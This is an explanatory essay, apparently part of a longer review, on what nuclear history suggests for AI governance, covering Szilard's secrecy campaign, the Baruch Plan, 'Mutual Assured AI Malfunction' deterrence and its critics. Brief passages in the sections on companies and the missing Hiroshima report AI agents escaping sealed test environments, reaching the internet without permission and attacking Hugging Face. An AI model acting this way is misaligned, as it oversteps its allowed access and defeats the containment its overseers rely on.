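Export controls restrain countries that lack advanced chips but leave the leading countries free to race. Two other ideas from nuclear history apply to the leading countries. One is to put a dangerous technology under common control before it spreads, as some scientists and officials tried to do with atomic energy between 1939 and 1946. The other is deterrence, in which each power holds back because it expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate them.

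### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy in science. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time.

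The discovery of fission made the question urgent, because a chain reaction would be possible if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructs what followed from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, answered Szilard's first request for secrecy with "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was the only other one doing the crucial experiment. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he asked that nobody publish if fission released neutrons. But his letter also promised a cable if the New York physicists agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

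Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, so Szilard kept trying to persuade physicists to withhold their results. By early April he had the support of two prominent British physicists, a rival laboratory in Washington and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who doubted that a bomb was feasible. Joliot refused because he believed in open science and feared losing the credit and the money for his work on nuclear power. He also did not believe that every laboratory would keep a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees, and he had heard of an American news story that made it seem the secret was already out. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

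A second attempt, in 1940, went better. Fermi reluctantly held back a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. In June the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them. Within weeks he and a few colleagues were censoring all American fission research, with no help from the government.

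*New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI and published the summary. She concludes that he probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons. A single refusal was enough to defeat his secrecy scheme in 1939, and physicists accepted censorship a year later largely because German troops were overrunning France. Voluntary secrecy about AI would need the agreement of many more laboratories, in countries that are not fighting a common enemy. Even then it might not hold. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, in light of the atomic spies, expects the key ideas of an AI project to leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos.

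### From Bohr's appeals to the Baruch Plan

Bohr took a different approach and asked governments to cooperate. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating its control. Otherwise, he warned, there would be an arms race after the war. His memorandum to Roosevelt called for a full exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security, but it did not explain how control would work. Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made a good impression, but he had mainly raised suspicions that he might be a security risk.

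*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how ideas like Bohr's nevertheless became American policy within two years. In December 1945, four months after Hiroshima, Stalin agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The next month, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Its consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, finished a detailed plan in March 1946.

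The Acheson-Lilienthal Report held that inspection alone would not be enough. It proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every mine, refinery and plant that could serve a weapons programme. Governments could still operate power stations with material from the authority. Cheating would be easier to recognise than under inspection alone, because any government found with its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

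President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" and rewrote the plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
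|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The UN authority owns them | Private industry runs them | No international ownership |
| Plants that could make bomb material | The UN authority owns them | The UN authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| Violations | Openness gives early warning | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country's own laws set the penalty, and the veto stays |
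| American bombs | Handed over in the last stages | Kept until late in the process | Destroyed within three months |

In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions ended the plan, because it could not control Soviet uranium without Soviet consent.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of the stages was a large part of the problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union had to let outsiders survey its uranium first, while the United States went on making bombs. Washington could then have stopped the process, having learned a great deal and given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. The plan required it to give up both before the United States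 decided whether to go ahead.

Soviet leaders had other reasons to object. Inspectors could have found targets for American bombers, and foreigners travelling around the country might have weakened the regime. The United States and its allies also dominated the UN, so the United States would probably have controlled the authority in practice. Baruch put much of his effort into abolishing the veto, which mattered less because, as Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war over it whatever the Security Council decided.

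A fairer plan would probably have failed too. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe and expected their monopoly to last for years. By mid-1946 the Truman administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe add that, however the plan was drafted, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Daley finds much the same trade-off in monitoring AI chips.

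### What a shock makes possible

The plan got surprisingly far. A government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history officially proposed to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe's more hopeful lesson is that ideas that would normally sound naive can sometimes become policy. They think the proposal was possible because the technology was extremely disruptive and a terrible war had convinced people that ordinary politics had failed.

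The United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, and by the following summer the administration had lost hope of an agreement on international control. If a shock from AI created a similar opportunity, governments would have less than a year to agree, so somebody would need to have worked out a detailed plan beforehand. Support may also be shallower than it looks, as it was with Baruch and his team, who backed international control only as long as it required no real sacrifice from the United States. And AI may never cause a comparable shock, or may cause one too late. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that governments might have to act on a danger nobody has yet seen. They also warn that all these lessons rest on a single case.

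Boudreaux and colleagues are less hopeful in their 2025 RAND report, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*. In Hatz's summary, they argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. They contrast the plan with the NPT, which in their view had to wait until the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Robichaud's essay in Asterisk, *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, likewise describes the superpowers as tacit partners by the mid-1960s.

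A difference in terms weakens the comparison with the NPT. Baruch's plan would have made each superpower give up its bombs or its hope of getting them, whereas the NPT let both keep their arsenals and put most of the burden on other countries. The NPT might therefore have been easier to agree on even without mutual vulnerability. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is better evidence for Boudreaux and colleagues' argument, because the superpowers limited their own missile defences after each had become vulnerable to the other.

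A cap on the size of AI training runs would face the same objection as Baruch's stages. If it took effect while American companies were ahead, China could reasonably see it as a way of keeping them ahead, especially as American export controls already deny Chinese companies the best chips. A higher limit for the country that is behind might solve this, but the leading country would have to agree to give up its lead.

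### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that the leading AI powers have already become vulnerable to each other in a new way. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack.

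Hendrycks and colleagues think a stalemate between states could postpone superintelligence without long treaty negotiations. In their account, a state that tries to build superintelligence alone endangers everyone if it loses control of the AI. If it keeps control, the AI might find a way to locate every hidden submarine or shoot down every missile, and rival states would lose their nuclear deterrent. Rivals have reason to fear for their survival either way, so they will disable the project before it is finished. Each state can foresee this, so none tries to build superintelligence alone.

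Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly serious steps that a state could take against a rival's AI project. Spies first find out what the rival is building. Hackers or insiders then secretly interfere with training so that the finished model performs badly. If that fails, the state can launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles will probably be unnecessary. They say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but they also suggest that states get better at sabotaging dangerous AI projects by hacking, so that they don't need to use missiles.

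They prefer this to two alternatives. In their view, a voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it, and neither side could check that the other had stopped. An American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission has recommended, would be easy to see from space, and China would respond before it succeeded.

### Whether the threat would work

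MAIM is a theory of preventive strikes, so Debs and Monteiro's inequality applies to it. A state attacks if it would lose less by attacking than it expects to lose from the rival's project. Suppose a rival's superintelligence would cause a loss of 100 and secret hacking a loss of only 2. Hacking is then worthwhile against any project with more than a 2 per cent chance of success. When sabotage loses a state so little, its threat is believable, but it is also tempted to attack projects that are probably harmless.

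The state that is considering such a project has its own calculation to make. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its rivals have an 80 per cent chance of discovering the project and that sabotage then works 70 per cent of the time. The chance that they stop it is

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

so the project survives 44 per cent of the time. A government that expected to win lasting dominance might accept those odds. In the Cold War, a state that launched a nuclear attack could expect its own destruction. A state whose AI project fails loses time and money, and it can try again. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium afterwards.

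Discovering a project in time may be difficult. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not its purpose, and American analysts misjudged both the Soviet and the Iraqi bomb projects. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI companies are easy to spy on, because a single unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program may be enough to get in. But they also want these companies to protect their model weights from terrorists and small hostile states, and much of the security that keeps out thieves would also keep out saboteurs. The best state hackers might still get in, but a company cannot easily aim for security that stops everyone except them.

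*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile attacks and be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by estimating that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They add that insiders could still sabotage it. This is a good argument that states cannot cheaply protect their data centres from missiles, but it does not address the critics' case, in which the software is secure and missiles are the only option left.

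They also suggest that states formally agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 not to build large missile defences. That treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. It covered radars and launchers, which satellites could see. A promise to leave software vulnerable would be much harder to check, and companies would have strong commercial reasons to break it. A stable form of MAIM might therefore need a negotiated agreement, which its proponents hope to avoid.

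The speed of AI progress could make this even harder. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI systems that do AI research on their own could compress a decade of progress into a year. If a rival needed three months to notice a project, decide and act, the project would by then have made the equivalent of thirty months of ordinary progress. Rivals would therefore have to strike early, when the evidence is weakest.

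The political scientist Sarah Kreps considers this kind of uncertainty dangerous. Her paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. She argues that most of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how close anyone is and may miscalculate. She thinks faster development could be more stable. If so, a stalemate that postponed superintelligence might prolong the most dangerous period.

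Secret sabotage may also fail to deter a government that mistakes it for a software bug. Training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, which makes sabotage easier to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues want every power to know in advance that the others are ready to sabotage its projects. This could make the general threat clear even when nobody can prove a particular attack, but it could also lead a government to retaliate for a failure that really was a bug.

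The largest uncertainty is whether a state would risk war with a nuclear power over a data centre. James Fearon, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a country with weaker AI could still defend itself with nuclear weapons and would have less reason to attack. Its leaders might still fear that their rival would lose control of the AI, but only if they took that danger seriously.

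Hendrycks and colleagues' argument has limited historical support. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Leaders discussed preventive action against larger rivals but held back. While only the United States had the bomb, several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build one, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known as a pacifist, called for at least threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the United States did not attack because the public was tired of war, Soviet troops would probably have overrun Europe, and officials were too confident of their lead. They add that reliable intelligence about Soviet progress might have changed the decision. In the early 1960s American officials also considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not do it. Hendrycks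 and colleagues cite both episodes to show that fear of a rising rival makes leaders consider extreme measures, which is true, but in both cases the rival went on to build the bomb.

Hacking is less provocative than bombing, so states may be more willing to use it, and little theory predicts where they would stop. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes that strategists' thinking about AI is less developed than the theory of nuclear deterrence.

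### What governments have agreed

Diplomacy between China and the United States has so far dealt mostly with human control. In late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The next American administration was less interested in restraint. The National Institute for Public Policy notes that Vice President Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a plan for global AI governance.

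The two governments moved closer in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). President Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military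 SI* (November 2026).

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is closer to the exchange of information that Bohr wanted than to the plan in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, because companies and governments would keep their chips and models.

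Others want to stop superintelligence altogether. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 would do so, but it is still only a proposal. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, but Congress has not passed it. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI takes the Baruch Plan's failure as a warning that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit everyone, and it wants AI agreements to make giving up sovereignty politically easier.

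The incident channel could help with one weakness of MAIM, because a government could use it to ask whether a failed training run was an accident or an attack. But neither government has said publicly which kinds of sabotage it would tolerate or what it would treat as an act of war. The published accounts of the 2026 talks also do not mention any signed limit on how either country trains or uses AI.

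## The case that the nuclear comparison misleads

People who propose chip controls, an IAEA for AI or deterrence by sabotage assume that AI resembles the bomb in the ways that matter. Most of their critics accept that AI could be very dangerous but think nuclear history suggests the wrong remedies. They give several reasons, some much better than others.

### One weapon and a technology with many uses

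Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the broadest objection in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy, like electricity. Fission has civilian uses too, but nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the bomb matters far more in international politics. Most countries therefore lose little by giving up enrichment and reprocessing. They would lose something in nearly every industry by giving up advanced AI, so far more of them would refuse.

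Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot do without. They doubt chips will meet that condition for long. Trained models are even harder to control. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have been far less effective for digital goods than for physical ones.

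Critics of the comparison also point out that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI model depends on how good it is. The number of nuclear-armed states is a reasonable measure of how well nonproliferation is working, but AI has no equivalent measure. If freely available models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, keeping the best ones from a country may achieve little.

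Horowitz and Kahn would rather upgrade existing regulators and imitate bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. They worry that work on an IAEA for AI will take time and energy away from these efforts.

Supporters of nuclear-style controls can reply that they do not want to control all AI. Belfield's agency would deal with the largest training runs, and Sastry and colleagues would leave nearly all chips alone. Horowitz and Kahn also concede that superintelligence might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like the bomb, though in 2025 they considered the concept ambiguous and unproven. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could accept most of their article and still want something like the NPT.

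Their alternatives also suit some dangers better than others. Airlines have good reason to follow safety standards because they want to avoid crashes, but a terrorist group has no such reason. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe, and an AI agency with that power would restrict companies at least as much as some of the nuclear-inspired proposals would.

### Dangerous abilities that get cheaper

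Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a narrower argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that AI could help terrorists carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. She is responding to a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in *Superintelligence Strategy*, separate from MAIM, to keep such AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

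Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models at any given time and controlling a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Training the most advanced model gets more expensive every year, but a fixed level of ability, as Sastry and colleagues also warn, gets cheaper. If matching it costs C at first and the cost falls by a factor of k each year, then after t years it costs

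C / kᵗ

Suppose, with invented figures, that the first model with a dangerous ability costs $100 million to train, and that the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. The cost would be about $1.2 million after four years and about $15,000 after eight. A rule that covers only training runs above $10 million would miss new models with this ability after just over two years. A government could keep lowering the limit, but it would end up monitoring small companies and then private individuals.

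Toner shows how different this is from the nuclear case by imagining that bombs needed less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. Eventually anyone with enough land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In reality, the bomb has not become easy to build, and later projects have generally taken longer than the early ones.

Toner instead proposes preparing during the delay between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. Governments could help power companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these only as illustrations, since she is not an expert in grid security or biosecurity. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, and better testing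 can give earlier warning of dangerous abilities.

This works only if the defences are ready in time. If power companies need five years to replace vulnerable equipment and the buffer lasts two, they will be exposed for three years. Toner accepts that this could happen, and she is pessimistic about the world's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

She also limits her argument to misuse. She thinks export controls could realistically reduce how many developers can build the huge computing clusters needed for the most advanced models, and she is less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control. Her objection is therefore a strong one against trying to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists indefinitely, but it hardly affects proposals to limit the largest training runs. She has found that many supporters of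 nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view.

### Companies in charge

States designed and built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and move faster than governments can regulate them. This difference is emphasized in a September 2026 Foreign Affairs essay on the trouble with the nuclear analogy. According to the essay, there is also no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful model that anyone can use and improve.

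In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares AI executives with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. In both cases one person may make a decision that affects millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an order that would break the laws of war. AI executives answer to investors, and Gibbons thinks they face few consequences when they stray from their companies' stated missions.

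Gibbons also concludes that keeping nuclear weapons under control looks much easier than controlling AI. The American armed forces go to great lengths to make sure that nobody steals a nuclear weapon or launches one by accident, while AI companies make money by getting their models to as many users as possible. Companies do sometimes limit access, as Anthropic did when it first shared Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted users so that they could fix security flaws. But in July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test got out of their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

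The civilian nuclear industry offers a better comparison than the weapons programmes. Private companies run nuclear power stations in the United States, and a federal regulator licenses and inspects them. Hatz reviews studies that draw on this kind of regulation. Under the proposals in some of them, AI developers would have to show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit. Another study is about nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident, caps what it must pay and requires it to carry insurance.

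Rules like these could work when a company runs its model on its own computers, because a regulator could order the company to stop running it, much as a regulator can shut down a reactor. They would do little once the company had published the weights. The Foreign Affairs essay's objection about public release is therefore the stronger of its two objections.

Private control also affects the order in which governments can act, because a government cannot promise other countries much about models it has no legal power over. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is both more urgent and harder than designing international frameworks.

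### The missing Hiroshima

The Foreign Affairs essay also argues that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that their models left test environments and reached the internet without permission. These reports alarmed officials in Washington. But the incidents did no large-scale damage and mean little to most people, so they are unlikely to create lasting pressure for oversight.

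Hiroshima did not produce an agreement. Stalin responded with a crash programme, the Baruch Plan had failed by the end of 1946, and the NPT opened for signature 23 years after the bombing. The great powers never had a unified response, although several of the works that Hatz reviews assume they did when contrasting that period with today's disagreement about AI. They did share a clear idea of what the weapon could do. Governments still disagree about what AI could do, which makes negotiation harder whether or not there is an AI disaster.

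### How well nuclear governance worked

The Foreign Affairs essay argues that superpower pressure, high costs and domestic politics often did more than international institutions to stop the bomb from spreading. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand the pressure, and they got it. The essay therefore disputes that nuclear governance succeeded, which people who want to copy it usually infer from the fact that only nine states have the bomb and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

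The essay attributes much of the absence of nuclear war to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons.

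A short calculation shows how little the peaceful record proves. If the chance of nuclear war is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of 81 years without one is

(1 − p)⁸¹

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |

A 1 per cent risk of nuclear war each year would be alarming, but the world would still have had nearly an even chance of avoiding one until now. The absence of nuclear war therefore cannot show on its own that hotlines and arms control treaties made the world safe.

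The essay is less convincing on proliferation. It treats American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan as an alternative to the nonproliferation regime, when that pressure was one of the ways the regime worked. It also credits Israeli air strikes with destroying Iraq's programme, although Braut-Hegghammer found that the 1981 attack prompted Iraq to start a dedicated weapons programme.

Even if the essay is right on every point, its argument counts against copying nuclear governance but not against studying it, since it took detailed study of the history to learn how close it came to disaster.

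### A Manhattan Project for AI

The comparison has also encouraged some American officials to race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks such talk misdirects policy, because the government needs time to deal with AI's many dangers.

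Albert Einstein came to regret signing Leo Szilard's 1939 letter, which warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be building an atomic bomb. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) explains why the episode should worry anyone who wants to race. No other country had a serious programme during the war, so the American effort did not beat a rival to the bomb. It brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner and gave Soviet spies something to steal. The article accepts that the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany, but better intelligence might have made the project unnecessary.

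Some evidence suggests that Americans are misjudging a rival again. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that technology companies have spent years warning of a race with China, often while seeking government contracts or lighter regulation. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The article also reports that these warnings may misrepresent China's aims.

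Defenders of the race can answer that China is a much more visible competitor than wartime Germany was. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so anyone can test them. This is a fair reply, but good commercial models do not show that the Chinese government is running a crash programme to build superintelligence, which the Manhattan Project comparison implies.

The historian Adam Tooze makes a different objection in a Financial Times column of October 2026, that AI development is not led by the state as the Manhattan Project was. The project was a model of industrial policy and opened an era of government-funded university research, which the Trump administration opposes. AI grew out of search engines and advertising, and companies now pay for it with help from Wall Street. On this view, a government that calls its AI effort a Manhattan Project without adopting that state-led structure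 creates wartime urgency without gaining control of the work.

The comparison does not have to encourage racing, though. Hendrycks and colleagues also draw on nuclear history but oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Earlier that year, one of them, Alexandr Wang, had taken out a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

### What Hatz's defence concedes

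Hatz argues that most of these criticisms miss the point, because people use the nuclear comparison for purposes that don't require AI to be much like the bomb. In the 43 works she reviews, the comparison provides concepts for thinking about rivalry and warnings about policies that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, an international monopoly on AI chips may seem less absurd if governments once seriously considered international ownership of uranium mines.

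She gives two good examples of useful concepts. Stafford and colleagues combined theories of nuclear arms races and patent races. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it may encourage developers to release less mature systems sooner. Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with China and the Soviet Union. He found that sharing more complex technology required more trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Countries that want to cooperate on AI safety may well face the same problem.

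But we cannot tell from a concept alone which situation we are in. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, considers two games that Cold War strategists used. Suppose, with invented scores, that two countries each get 3 if both slow down, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. If each gets 2 when both race, racing is better whatever the other country does. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agreement to slow down would need enforcement. If each gets 0 when both race, because the result is a catastrophe, a country that expects its rival to race does better to slow down. This is Chicken, which Kluth thinks fits AI better. Whether it does depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether both governments believe in the danger, and we cannot learn either from nuclear history.

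Hatz's choice of studies also favours her conclusion. She included only works that use nuclear history to draw insights for AI, and left out those that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Nearly everyone who writes a work of the kind she included will have found some use for the comparison. She also offers no evidence that bold precedents make policymakers more willing to cooperate, and talk of a new Manhattan Project shows that such precedents can inspire a race just as easily.

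Hatz largely agrees with the critics about policy templates. She accepts that AI and nuclear technology are not nearly similar enough for a policy to be transferred directly, and that copying the IAEA would be inappropriate. Horowitz and Kahn were mainly arguing against such templates. The Foreign Affairs essay calls history a productive starting point, which is close to her position. Her defence works against the view that nuclear history has nothing to teach, but few of the critics here hold that view.

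The nuclear comparison is probably most useful for suggesting policies, which researchers then have to test against evidence about AI. This use falls between copying an institution and merely borrowing ideas. For example, controlling an essential input can work for any technology if the input is scarce, hard to replace and easy to find. Researchers can determine whether chips meet these conditions without deciding whether AI is like the bomb.

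### One history and many episodes

Even a careful comparison has to rely on a single history. Hatz notes Toby Ord's point that history has no direct counterfactuals, which also makes the NPT's effect so hard to measure.

Nuclear history is also long and varied enough to support very different policies, depending on which episode a person chooses.

| Episode | Lesson for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
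| Physicists' secrecy, 1939–40 | Researchers should withhold dangerous results | One refusal defeated the first attempt |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | The government should race to be first | The feared rival was far behind |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Put the technology under international control | The plan failed |
| Superpower deterrence, from the 1950s | Mutual danger can restrain rivals | Leaders may not think AI endangers them |
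| NPT, 1968 | Limit the technology to a few countries | The nuclear powers kept their weapons |
| Civilian nuclear power | License companies and make them liable | Nobody can recall published weights |

People can easily choose a policy first and then find an episode of nuclear history to support it. Even those who agree that AI could threaten humanity disagree about which period to study. Tooze points out that the bombs of 1945 could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that a danger on the scale people now fear from AI arrived only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's research centre CISAC, instead compares AI with nuclear winter, the long global cooling that could follow a nuclear war. It warns that comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

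Hatz finds that early studies of AI mostly looked at the nuclear history of the 1940s, while more recent ones often look at the IAEA, the NPT and arms control. She suggests that AI may be developing so quickly that the most relevant comparison changes faster than researchers can study it.

The shortage of cases is worse for some questions than for others. The world has had only one NPT and one Baruch Plan, so claims about what makes a global agreement succeed rest on very little evidence. There is better evidence about how long followers take to catch up and what slows them down, because about twenty countries have run bomb programmes, some with foreign help or stolen designs and some without.

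## How quickly rivals catch up in AI

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. AI companies measure their leads in months, and much of the argument over chip controls, treaties and sabotage depends on how long a lead lasts and what shortens it.

The best public evidence is about open-weight models, because anybody can test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight model and finds the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a broad index of tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) makes a similar comparison for the research group Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes cybersecurity tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows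 down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Epoch average for Chinese models.

| Follower | Abilities compared | Time behind the leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (United States), December 2026 | General | 177 days |
| GLM-5.3 (China), October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (China), June 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | About 4 months |
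| GLM-5.2 (China), June 2026 | Simulated attack on a company network | About 7 months |
| Chinese models on average | General | About 7 months |

Kimi's lag depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. Raschka's figures show no steady trend either. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

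The true gaps are probably somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. Leading companies also hold some models back before releasing them, so ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's average. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, the company probably gave up much of "a several-month model lead".

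### What spies can carry away

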